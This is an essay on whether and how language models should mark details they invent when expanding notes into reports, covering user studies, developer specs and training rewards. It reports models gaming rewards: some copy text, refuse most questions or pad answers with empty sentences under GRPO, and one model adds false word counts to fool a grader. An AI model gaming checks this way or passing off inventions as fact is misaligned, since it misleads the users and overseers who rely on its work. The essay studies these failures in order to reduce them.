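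Whether marking helps overall depends on how many of the inventions it covers. Suppose that a share *m* of them carry a mark, and that the reader catches a share *c* of the marked ones and *u* of the unmarked ones. The reader then catches

*mc* + (1 − *m*)*u*

of the total. InkSync's results give rough values for some of these. Readers caught 23.4% of the errors without any marks and 43.5% with them, and nearly all of the errors in the second group probably carried a warning. In the worst case, readers would stop checking unmarked text altogether, so that *u* is zero. Marking would still catch more errors than no marking as long as it covered at least 54% of them, since 0.54 × 43.5% is about 23.4%. This is only an illustration, because those rates come from one small study with planted errors.

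The average also doesn't show which inventions go unmarked. They are likely to be the ones the model misclassifies as ordinary inference or standard wording, such as "without further incident" in Axon's sample. These are also the inventions human readers are most likely to accept.

Even a marking system that worked correctly would miss some errors, because they come from the source. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) recounts a case from Heber City, Utah, where an AI tool wrote in a report that a police officer had turned into a frog. The Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background, and the software had treated its soundtrack as part of the incident. The model had no gap to mark, and a checker comparing the report with the transcript might have found support for the claim. The police noticed the error because it was absurd, but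 they might have missed one that came from a crime drama.

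## Should a model mark what it has invented?

The engineer's supervisor has not seen Pump 3. If the report describes a conversation with the site manager, the supervisor believes it because the engineer was there and sent the account. Philosophers call this relying on testimony, which means accepting a claim on the word of someone in a position to know. The model was not in that position, but its additions go out under the engineer's name, so the supervisor trusts them as the engineer's own account. If the site manager later denies the conversation, the engineer will have to explain it.

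This is the main reason for marking invented details. The other is that dealing with a marked detail takes the engineer much less effort than searching for unmarked ones.

### What a mark is worth

Whether a mark is worth the few seconds that the engineer spends on it depends on the detail. Suppose that:

- the detail is false with probability *p*;
- a mark raises the chance that the engineer catches a false detail by *g*;
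- a false detail that reaches the supervisor costs *H* in time and trouble;
- dealing with the mark costs *c*.

The mark then pays for itself if

*p* × *g* × *H* > *c*.

In the InkSync experiment, warnings with suggested searches raised the share of false suggestions that writers kept out by about 20 percentage points, so *g* might be about 0.2. If a mark takes 10 seconds to deal with, and the conversation with the site manager is as likely to be invented as real, marking it is worthwhile when a false claim would waste more than 100 seconds. A supervisor who puts off dealing with the pump because of that claim could lose far more time than that.

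The inference that the part is for Pump 3 is much less likely to be wrong. If such inferences are wrong one time in fifty, marking one is worthwhile only if a mistake would waste more than 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a model could reasonably mark the conversation and not the inference.

### Reasons not to mark

Some users want the model to invent things. A story about a lighthouse keeper doesn't need a highlight on the keeper's name, and a designer who asks for ten fake customer reviews to test a web page knows they are fake. Marking individual details would be useless in both cases. But fake reviews can end up on a live website, and a line at the top labeling them as samples would make that less likely. The engineer who asked for 150 words was choosing a length, not asking for fiction, and probably never thought about where the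 extra claims would come from.

Writing for someone else also differs from speaking for oneself. A speechwriter who drafts "I grew up on a farm" isn't claiming to have grown up on one. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to think and behave, draws a similar distinction. It separates sincere assertions, which the speaker puts forward as true, from performative ones, which aren't lies because both sides understand that they don't express the speaker's own view. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists playing devil's advocate or another character as examples. "I informed the site manager" might count as performative too, since the "I" is the engineer.

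The pump report doesn't fit this description well. The engineer understands that the model isn't describing a visit of its own, but doesn't know that the conversation is made up. The supervisor may not know that a model wrote the report. Most of the exceptions Mowshowitz allows in his own code of honesty require either that everyone knows the words don't carry their usual meaning, or that the participants have agreed to permit falsehoods, as players of the board game Diplomacy do. He also excepts some dealings with bureaucracy and paperwork. That might cover a form that nobody reads, but the supervisor will use this report to decide what to do about a leaking pump.

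When the model returns the draft, it also makes its own implicit claim that the draft is a write-up of the engineer's notes, which isn't true for four of the report's twelve claims. The model should tell the engineer about those four, just as a good speechwriter who had made up the farm would tell the politician before the speech.

Marks make a draft harder to read. Axon's short sample police report has seven gaps, and a writer who faces twenty highlights may clear them all without checking them. The pump report needs only four, one for each invented detail, and the software could hide them until the engineer is ready to check. If a draft needs twenty, the model had too little material for the length and should have prompted the writer for more or written less.

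Marking a few inventions may also make the rest of the text look safer than it is. By the rough estimate from InkSync, marking a little over half of the inventions would still help, even if readers stopped checking everything else. Leaving inventions unmarked doesn't avoid this problem, because every sentence then looks equally safe. A model can limit the false reassurance by explaining what the marks cover, for example, "I've marked details that weren't in your notes, but I haven't checked the notes themselves."

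A harder objection to answer is that nobody can draw a clear line between inference and invention. The dispute over clinical notes suggests that two careful people would mark the same report differently. Still, few would call the site manager's agreement an inference from eleven words of notes, and a model can mark doubtful cases with ordinary words such as "probably" and "presumably". Unlike a highlight, these words still reach the final reader when someone pastes the text into an email.

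Words like "presumably" sound odd in the engineer's own voice, though. "The part is presumably for Pump 3" makes no sense coming from the person who ordered it. Such words work better in a summary of someone else's material. When the text is in the user's voice and the user knows the answer, the model would do better to ask.

### Ways to avoid inventing

A model that has too little material doesn't have to invent anything, marked or unmarked. It has at least four other options:

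| Response | What the engineer might see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | "Where was the leak, and can the pump keep running?" | No draft until the engineer answers |
| Write less | The four facts from the notes, in twenty words | Too short if the length is a real requirement |
| Stay as vague as the notes | "Pump 3 has a leak, and a repair is in hand." | Vague wording can imply more than the notes |
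| Leave a placeholder | "The leak was coming from [location of leak]." | The engineer may delete the gap instead of filling it |

Asking is the only one of these options that can bring in new, true information before the model writes. It works badly when nobody is there to answer, as when a company's software turns hundreds of records into text overnight. It also becomes tiresome if the model asks about every gap. A sensible limit is to ask only about details that could change what the reader does. Whether the pump is safe to run matters much more to the supervisor than how many litres of water were on the floor.

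A shorter text suits people who named a length out of habit. The model can explain that the notes are enough for about 50 words and offer to write more if the engineer adds to them. This doesn't help if a form requires at least 150 words.

Vague prose written to reach the word count can mislead the supervisor. A vague sentence is less likely to be false than a specific one because it claims less, but the supervisor may read a specific meaning into it. For example, "a repair is in hand" suggests that somebody has arranged the repair, when the notes mention only an order for a part. A page of such sentences also wastes the supervisor's time.

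Placeholders work best in documents with a fixed set of expected details. "[Was there any water on the floor?]" is a better placeholder than "[amount of water on the floor]", which assumes that there was some.

The best reply to the engineer is probably the twenty-word report, followed by a question about where the leak is and whether the pump can keep running. The engineer can then send the short version at once or answer the question and get a longer one.

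### A story, a job application and an incident report

The right response depends on who will rely on the text and whether the user knows the missing facts.

A model doesn't need to mark invented details in a short story, because the user has asked for them and readers don't take them as fact. Asking the user about the details first would mostly cause delay, since a fictional lighthouse keeper's name can't be wrong. Stories about real people are an exception. If the model writes a line of dialogue in which a serving mayor talks about taking bribes, someone may later quote it as fact, so the model should add a note that it made the line up.

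Suppose someone asks a model to write a one-page job application from the notes "three years at water company, led small team, fewer pump failures". The model might write that the applicant led six people, cut failures by 30% and has long admired the new employer. The applicant can make the claim of admiration more or less true by agreeing with it, but agreeing with the team size or the 30% figure doesn't make either true, and the employer will rely on both.

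The model can therefore suggest motives freely, but should ask how large the team was and how much failures fell. If the applicant wants a draft immediately, a placeholder such as "[size of reduction, if you know it]" is better than a marked guess, because the applicant would be tempted to keep a flattering and plausible number.

An incident report calls for the most restraint. Suppose the notes read: "Fri 3pm, J slipped near Pump 3, floor wet, sore wrist, sent home." If the model's input also mentions a leak at the pump, it may write that J slipped on water from the pump. An investigator would have to establish where the water came from, even though the inference looks ordinary. An insurer or a court might read the report years later, when nobody remembers clearly what happened.

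Here the model should ask open questions while the writer's memory is fresh, such as "Do you know where the water came from?", and then write a short report. If the writer doesn't know, the report should say "source of water not known". If a required field is still empty, a placeholder is safer than a guess. Reading even a marked guess could change what the writer remembers, as Stanley warned about AI drafts of police reports.

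### What the developers' rules imply

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that favour disclosure in general, but readers must infer how those rules apply to invented details in a user's document.

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency means that the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it has done and what it is unsure of. Care includes following relevant professional norms and doing work that people can rely on.

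Inventing details without marking them seems to break both principles. A model that states a guess about the shaft seal as fact isn't truthful about what it knows, and the engineer can't rely on a report that contains a made-up conversation. OpenAI's notes on the October revision, reprinted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mention new guidance on context, memory, personalisation, human agency and oversight, but they announce no rule about details that a model adds to a user's document.

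The closest recent change came in August, when OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A premise normally comes from the user, so this guidance would apply if an engineer's notes named the wrong pump, but it doesn't obviously apply when the model adds a site manager the notes never mentioned.

The Spec also ranks its rules by how easily a user can set them aside. A user can explicitly override a user-level principle, while a guideline is a weak default that can give way to an implicit wish (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Do not lie" as a user-level principle and lists stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as a guideline.

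If those levels still apply, a request for 150 words doesn't permit the model to lie, because the engineer never explicitly asked it to. The same request could override the guideline on stating assumptions, since someone who wants finished prose may not want a list of assumptions. Whether the model may leave the invented conversation unmarked therefore depends largely on whether the conversation is a lie or an unstated assumption, which depends on whether the model is asserting that it happened.

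Other passages favour telling the user. In discussing harm from a model's own mistakes, the superseded October 2025 version recommended expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make informed decisions (OpenAI, 2025). The current text, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, says a model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Marking an invented detail or asking about it similarly leaves the engineer to decide what goes into the report.

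OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the Spec as an attempt to make explicit how the company intends its models to behave. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A rule in the Spec is therefore weak evidence of what ChatGPT does when it expands a user's notes.

Anthropic's constitution describes a character more than it lists rules, which is how Mowshowitz contrasts it with the other company's document. Askell and colleagues write that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. The constitution distinguishes sincere from performative assertions, but that distinction alone doesn't settle how to classify a report that the user will send as their own. One could argue for marking inventions from honesty, because the model sincerely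 presents the draft as a write-up of the notes, or from care for the people who will use the report. The second argument is simpler, because an invented assurance about the pump can do the same damage whoever asserts it.

### Rules for writers

English Wikipedia bans the additions. Its editors may not use language models to generate or rewrite article content, except for translation and light editing of their own writing. The guideline, quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), lets editors use a model's suggestions for "basic copyedits" after a human review, "provided the LLM does not introduce content of its own". The guideline also warns that a model can go beyond the request and change the meaning so that the cited sources no longer support the text. GPT-5 mini's grammar revision of the student essay about self-driving cars would have broken this guideline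 because it added at least five claims.

Another copy of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models uses the word "refinements" for the permitted edits, which sounds slightly broader, but the ban on new content is the same. Wikipedia's page on large language models explains that the restrictions exist because a request for a whole article can produce "outright fabrication, complete with fictitious references".

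A ban suits an encyclopedia, where every claim should have a published source. Even a labeled guess does not belong in an article, and an editor who wants to add a fact can look for a source. The pump report describes a visit that only the engineer can vouch for, so a marked guess there can help the engineer remember what happened.

Other institutions make the person whose name is on the text responsible for checking it. Manitoba's medical regulator requires doctors to verify AI content before it enters a record, and California requires police officers to sign that the facts in an AI-assisted report are correct. After the invented Poilievre quotation, the editors of the *New York Times* wrote that the reporter should have checked what the tool produced. Marking invented content is compatible with all of these rules and would make checking easier, because the doctor, officer or reporter would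 know which statements to check first.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Much of the argument about marking depends on facts that an experiment could establish. Researchers could film people taking part in an event, then have them make brief notes and ask a model to expand the notes into a report. Each person would randomly receive a draft with unmarked additions, a draft with marked additions, a draft with placeholders, or a few questions followed by a draft. The researchers could then compare the reports people sent with the film to count the remaining false statements, and measure how long each method took.

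The same experiment could test whether marks make people careless about the unmarked text. Afterwards, the researchers could show participants what the model added and ask whether they had wanted it. If most people who requested a longer text were happy with invented details, the case for marking would be weaker, at least for documents that nobody else relies on.

Other disagreements would remain whatever the results. Suppose that marks halved the number of false statements but added a minute to each document. People could agree on those figures and still disagree about whether to spend the extra minute on every document, including routine emails.

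People also disagree about what a model owes to readers other than its user. An engineer might tell a model to make up details in a report for a supervisor and leave them unmarked. The engineer has agreed to this, but the supervisor hasn't. People who think of the model as a word processor will blame only the engineer for the false report. Those who think of it as a hired assistant will expect it to refuse, because an assistant who knowingly writes a false report for someone else to rely on shares the blame.

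## How could training reward marking instead of silent invention?

A developer's published rules describe what a model should do, but its behavior depends heavily on how its outputs score in training. A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Its developer then scores its outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. If a report with an invented conversation scores better than a short report followed by a question, the model will learn to invent conversations.

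### Graders who never saw the pump

Much of this scoring relies on people comparing two outputs for the same request and choosing the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Suppose a grader receives the engineer's notes with both the twenty-word version of the report and the 150-word version that includes the shaft seal and the site manager. The grader wasn't at the site and can't tell whether the conversation took place. The engineer asked for 150 words, so the longer report will probably win unless the grader checks every sentence against the notes.

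This is a plausible cause of invention, but there is little direct evidence for it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can be rated higher than an admission of ignorance. That claim comes from earlier work, and preferring confident wording isn't the same as preferring added detail. Graders' preferences also depend on their instructions. When Dhingra and colleagues told raters to treat any information from outside the table as a fault, the raters preferred a model's sentences to Wikipedia's fuller ones.

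*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) studied small models that write out their reasoning before answering a question about a given text. Training that rewarded only correct answers made unfaithful steps more common in reasoning that ended correctly. A reward for reports that please a grader could reinforce invented details in the same way, although the study didn't cover long documents.

### Tests that pay for a guess

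Tests of question answering usually give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric suggests that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

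Accuracy alone can hide a large difference in how often two models give wrong answers. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, o4-mini answered 24% of the factual questions in a test called SimpleQA correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the other 52%. o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy, but if the test added a point for each correct answer and subtracted one for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

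*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scoring would discourage developers from adopting a remedy. With the remedy, each of four models answered SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice and abstained from any question where its two answers disagreed. The table gives average scores per question, without and with the remedy.

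| Model | No penalty for errors | One point off for each error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The remedy lowers every score in the first column and raises every score in the second, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *L* points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

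These results show that common scoring methods favour guessing, but not that the scoring caused the models to guess. The argument for a causal link is that developers choose data and training methods by their effect on headline scores. This is likely, but neither paper tests it. OpenAI also released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy score.

Scoring can't be the only cause either, because the training text also contributes. Models learn from reference texts that include details missing from their sources, and Kalai and colleagues prove that even error-free text leaves a model with a tendency to guess. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model that has only learned to predict words to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The engineer's visit doesn't appear in the training text at all, but the model has learned how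 site reports usually read, so it can complete one plausibly without knowing what happened on Tuesday.

Expanding notes also differs from answering a test question, because a model that runs out of notes can still restate the four facts in them, while a model that can't answer a question has nothing else to write. But the same scoring gives no credit for leaving out doubtful details or asking for clarification, which is what the engineer needs.

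### A dial and a separate branch

Before ChatGPT's release in 2022, researchers had ways to control unsupported additions in small networks trained on WikiBio, which pairs Wikipedia fact boxes with articles' opening sentences. Most of those sentences contain information that isn't in the box. Deleting the worst examples left too little to learn from, so Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, kept all the examples and told the model how much unsupported material each one contained.

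The method has three steps:

1. Give every training sentence a hallucination score from 0 to 1.
2. Sort the scores into five bands and put a tag for the band in front of the fact box.
3. After training, always use the tag for the lowest band.

The simpler of two scores was the share of the sentence's words that didn't occur in the box. The other compared a model that was given the box with one that wasn't. It counted a word as unsupported if the model without the box gave it a higher probability and the model with the box had predicted a different word. This second score can accept words that are inferred from the box. For example, one sentence called Ozren Nedoklan a Yugoslav footballer and manager, while his box listed clubs and years as a manager but no occupation. Word overlap gave the sentence a high hallucination score and the comparison gave it zero, even though the box didn't mention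 Yugoslavia.

Human raters judged 51% of the ordinary model's sentences faithful, compared with 76% for the version trained on word overlap and 66% for the version trained on the comparison. The word-overlap version covered an average of 4.3 facts from the box, and the other two covered 4.5. A model can therefore learn both faithful and unfaithful writing from the same mixed data, as long as something in the input distinguishes them.

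A single tag covers a whole sentence, however, even if only one word is unsupported. In *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021) labelled each word instead. A word that appeared in the box counted as fully supported. Any other word was scored by how often it occurred alongside similar entries elsewhere in the data. The method then averaged the scores within each phrase, so that all the words in a date of birth, for example, got the same label.

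The part of the network that chose words had three branches, for content, hallucination and fluency. The fluency branch was always active. One training sentence was "Giuseppe Mariani was an Italian art director", but the box didn't give his nationality. The content branch was active while the network learned "art director", and the hallucination branch was active instead while it learned "Italian". When the finished model wrote new sentences, the researchers set the weights to 0.4 for content, 0.1 for hallucination and 0.5 for fluency.

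By the researchers' own labels, 1.43% of this model's words were hallucinated, compared with 4.20% for a standard model and 23.82% for the Wikipedia sentences. A model trained on sentences with the unsupported words cut out had a rate of only 0.74%, but it wrote stunted text such as "wayne r. dynes is a professor". The labels covered only about 60% of the words that people had marked as unsupported, so the true rates were probably higher.

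Both methods suppress additions without showing them to a reader. But Rebuffel and colleagues' labels contain the information needed to mark a span, since they separate "Italian" from "art director". A developer could train a model to print such labels instead of using them only to guide its choice of words.

### Checking drafts against the source

More recent methods score a large language model's output with a checker, usually a judge model that decides whether the source supports a sentence or claim. The simplest reward is the share of sentences or claims that pass. Eight of the pump report's twelve claims are restatements, inferences or general background. If a lenient checker passed all eight and rejected the other four, the report would score 67%. The model could raise that to 83% by adding twelve harmless remarks about pumps, without removing any inventions.

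*MedAgent-R1* (2026), a system that searches for medical evidence and then answers, avoids this by setting a minimum standard for each claim. Every claim must cite a specific piece of evidence, and the model earns credit for accuracy only if its claims meet the standard. Well-supported claims therefore can't make up for a fabricated one. Because the model also chooses what to look up, it could search less to leave itself less evidence to be faithful to. A model expanding the engineer's notes can't do this, because the notes are fixed.

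Rewards can also be based on knowledge the model has already demonstrated, rather than on a source. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) splits long answers into claims and uses this knowledge to reward them for truth and for covering the relevant facts. This suits general questions, but in the pump report it would accept the remark about worn seals and provide no basis for judging the site manager's reply.

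Other methods train on pairs of texts, one better and one worse. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) made the worse summary by planting errors in a good one. They had a model replace names and other specifics with false ones, then reword some sentences and add information the source didn't support. Because they planted the errors themselves, they didn't need a checker to find them.

| Model size (parameters) | Faithfulness before | After training on good summaries | After training on pairs |
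|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The planted errors helped the two smaller models, but the larger ones gained nothing beyond what they had already learned from good examples. Subtle errors worked best. The smallest model scored only 0.71 when trained on pairs in which much of the text had changed, and Lakara and colleagues warn that a model may learn to recognise the style of the better text instead of its faithfulness.

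The bluntest approach is to train a model to quote its sources. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, noticed that models that copied more from their sources wrote fewer unsupported passages. They built pairs of answers in which the preferred one reused the source's sentences, and trained models on only 365 samples. On FaithEval, a test in which the supplied text conflicts with what models have learned, the trained models' accuracy was 12.2 to 24.5 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method.

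Copying would help a tool that extracts quotations, where the exact words matter, as they did in the retracted Ars Technica article. But copying can't expand eleven words of notes into 150.

### Paying a model to admit doubt

All of these methods try to remove unsupported claims. Marking needs a reward that treats an admitted guess differently from a silent one. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, come closest. They trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker while reasoning about a factual question, whenever it was unsure of something. The reward depended on both the final answer and the marker:

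| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0.0 |

Adding a marker lowers the score by 1.5 points if the answer is right and raises it by 2 if the answer is wrong, so a model gains on average by using the marker whenever its chance of being right is below about 57%.

Averaged over six sets of questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%. Some of that gain may have little to do with uncertainty, because the untrained model used the required answer format only 59% of the time and the trained one almost always did.

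Guo and colleagues also trained a model to finish with a number *p* between 0 and 1 for its confidence. A right answer earned 2*p* − *p*², and a wrong one earned −*p*². If the model's real chance of being right is *q*, its expected reward is

*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*pq* − *p*²,

which is highest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating and understating confidence both lose points. Before training, the model had stated a confidence above 0.7 in 89% of its wrong answers. Afterwards it did so in 4%, and its accuracy was slightly higher.

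OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that could admit faults in a separate report after each answer. The report lists the explicit and implicit instructions, assesses whether the answer followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A reward model scores the report only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the answer's score, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault.

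In one published example, the user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the count was right. It acknowledged in its confession that it had not met the requirement. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to report it in 4.4% of cases.

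For the engineer, a confession would work like the list of assumptions below a clean draft. But a confession covers whether the model followed its instructions, and "write a 150-word report" doesn't explicitly forbid additions. OpenAI found that most of the violations confessions missed occurred when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Both are likely when a model expands notes. The method also leaves the invented content in the text, and OpenAI calls it a proof of concept.

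None of these experiments tested expansion from notes. *TrueBrief* covers summaries, and the experiments on marking uncertainty used questions with known answers. Those experiments show that models can learn to signal doubt when rewarded for it, but not how well the same training would work on a report with a dozen claims.

### What should a mark earn?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how such a reward could work for expansion, and how it could go wrong. Suppose that each detail in a draft earns 1 point if the model leaves it unmarked and 0.6 if the model marks it. A checker catches an unmarked detail that lacks support with probability 0.3 and then deducts a penalty *L*. Marked details carry no penalty.

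If the model can detect that it made up the conversation with the site manager, stating it without marking it earns 1 − 0.3*L* on average. Marking it earns 0.6, which is higher when *L* is above 1.33. Below that, leaving it unmarked earns more on average, despite the occasional penalty.

Usually a model can't be sure whether a checker would find support for a detail. If the chance that a detail lacks support is *p*, a silent statement earns 1 − 0.3*pL*, and marking pays when

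*p* > 1.33/*L*.

| Penalty | The model marks a detail if its chance of lacking support is more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | Never marks |
| 4 | 1 in 3 |
| 20 | 1 in 15 |
| 100 | 1 in 75 |

Suppose the inference that Friday's call is about delivery has a 1 in 5 chance of being unsupported, and the inference that the part is for Pump 3 has a 1 in 50 chance. With a penalty of 4, the model marks the shaft seal and the site manager but neither of these inferences. With a penalty of 20, it also marks the purpose of the call. With a penalty of 100, it marks the Pump 3 inference too, and the engineer gets a page full of highlights.

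A cautious developer would be tempted to set a high penalty because the checker misses 70% of inventions. The model would then mark anything slightly doubtful. It would score well, but the engineer might start clearing marks without reading them.

False alarms make this worse. If the checker wrongly flags 2% of supported details and the penalty is 20, each unmarked detail loses 0.4 points on average even when the notes fully support it, the same as it would lose by being marked. If the false alarm rate is any higher, the best policy is to mark every detail, including the leak.

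A better checker reduces the need for high penalties. If it caught 60% of inventions instead of 30%, a penalty of 10 would have the same effect as 20 does now, and each false alarm would reduce the reward by half as much. But the 30% is an average, and a checker's mistakes aren't random. If it always passes stock phrases such as "without further incident", no penalty will teach the model to mark them, because it gets a reward of 1 for leaving them unmarked and only 0.6 for marking them.

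Another flaw in this reward is that the model can raise its score by filling the draft with marked guesses, since a marked invention earns 0.6 and an omitted detail earns nothing. The developer could prevent this by giving points for a marked detail only if the reader needs it, or by scoring questions and placeholders as highly as marked guesses. Guo and colleagues used a simpler safeguard for their single-answer task, deducting points when the model used the marker more than twice.

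Developers could avoid some of the checker's errors by removing facts on purpose. They could shorten real site reports to a few notes each and record what they left out. If the notes omit where the leak was, any unmarked location in the model's draft is an unsupported addition, even if it matches the original report. The checker then has to look for one known detail instead of judging every sentence. As in *TrueBrief*, the developers would know where the fault was because they had created the conditions for it.

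### Better scores, emptier answers

Models also learn to earn rewards without doing what the developer wanted. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show how quickly this happens when the reward is the share of supported sentences. They used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, to train models to write long answers from retrieved passages. GRPO samples several answers to a question and makes those that score above average more likely.

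The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on one set of questions, with the reward on a scale of 0 to 100. An empty sentence is one that the question alone would support, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

| Training | Reward | Words per answer | Text copied | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 74 | 39% | 22% | 6% | 46% |
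| GRPO | 98.9 | 14 | 73% | 18% | 0% | 28% |
| GRPO, held close to the original model | 92.3 | 60 | 39% | 29% | 15% | 42% |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 37 | 12% | 67% | 65% | 20% |

All three kinds of training raised the reward but made the answers less useful. Each time the researchers closed one loophole, the model used another. With plain GRPO, it produced a few copied words. A penalty stopped the copying, but the model then refused most questions.

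Models get rewarded for copying because copied sentences are nearly always supported. In *RAGTruth*, human annotators marked 1.9% of copied sentences as unsupported, compared with 12.2% of sentences that models wrote themselves. The same pattern led Long and colleagues to train models to copy more, and the two studies don't really conflict. Copying does reduce fabrication, but rewarding it teaches a model little about supporting its own sentences.

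GRPO adds to the problem by treating all of an answer's sentences alike. If an answer scores well, the method reinforces its empty sentences along with its good ones. Rewarding the pump report as a whole would also reinforce a silent invention in an otherwise excellent draft.

Pham and colleagues therefore score each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, it contains more than the question does, and the passages support it. The method then compares each sentence with all the others sampled for that question. Across four models and five sets of questions, the error rate of self-written sentences typically fell by 38%, and the models wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own. People who checked one of the models found that the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%, which is still high.

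A drawback of the method is that it rewards supported sentences but not refusals, so the trained models refused less often, even when the passages didn't contain the answer. In those cases, the judge preferred the original model's refusal. A model trained this way to expand notes might use them better but be less likely to flag missing information.

A reward for marking would encourage other shortcuts. The model could write "an issue was identified with a pump", which the notes support but which is less useful than the notes themselves. It could also write one safe sentence and stop. Twenty words is the right length for the engineer's four notes but too short for four pages of notes, so the reward has to account for how much the source contains. A minimum length would only lead the model to add platitudes again.

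The model could also put one mark around the whole draft, labeled "some details may need checking". That would cover every invention without showing the engineer which details were invented. To prevent this, the reward would have to penalize marks on supported text, which makes it more important that the checker has few false alarms.

The hardest shortcut to detect is wording that gets inventions past the checker. The false word counts in the chef's letter are a small example, since they were there to persuade a grader. Judge models already miss changes of meaning in smoothly rewritten text, and a model trained against one judge for long enough may learn which phrasings that judge accepts. It might write "The worn seal, a common cause of such leaks, will need replacing", which combines an invented detail with a general truth. To guard against this, Pham and colleagues measured their results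 with judges that were not used in training.

OpenAI tested this risk by training a model with a weak judge that was easy to fool. As expected, the answers got worse while their scores improved. The model's confessions had an equally weak judge but became more accurate, because admitting that the answer had tricked its judge was the easiest way to score well. This is encouraging for listing invented details in a separate report, which doesn't have to reach a word count or impress a reader. But the experiments were small, and a model can only report the inventions it recognises.

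### Would the habit carry over?

Nobody could train a model on every kind of document that people write from notes. A developer might train it on site reports and clinical notes and hope that it would also mark invented details in a job application. Evidence on whether such training carries over to other kinds of document is limited and comes from tasks that resemble the training.

Pham and colleagues trained on two sets of questions and tested on three others. Errors fell slightly more on the new sets (38%) than on the familiar ones (32%), so the models hadn't just adapted to familiar material. OpenAI likewise tested confessions on kinds of misbehaviour that differed from the training data. But Pham and colleagues tested only question answering from passages, and OpenAI always sent the model a separate request for a confession, which an engineer who asks for a report doesn't do.

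Training on related data can also have unwanted effects. Song and colleagues' clean training pairs, for example, led the largest Qwen3 model to make fewer uncheckable claims but the smallest to make more.

Training also has to teach the model when not to mark unsupported details. A model that learned to mark every one would highlight a character's name in a short story, and users would soon ask it to stop. Training would need examples of fiction and sample data without marks, alongside reports and applications with them, so that the model learned to consider who would rely on the text.

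Stating the stakes in the request could help, as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. A company that sells software for incident reports could tell the model that an unmarked invention is a serious error, while a fiction app could tell it that inventions are welcome. Few people who type notes into a chatbot would think to add this, so the model would still have to work out the stakes. A useful test would give the model the same four notes with three requests, for a story, a job application and an incident report, in formats it hadn't trained on. The test would count both unmarked inventions and unnecessary marks.
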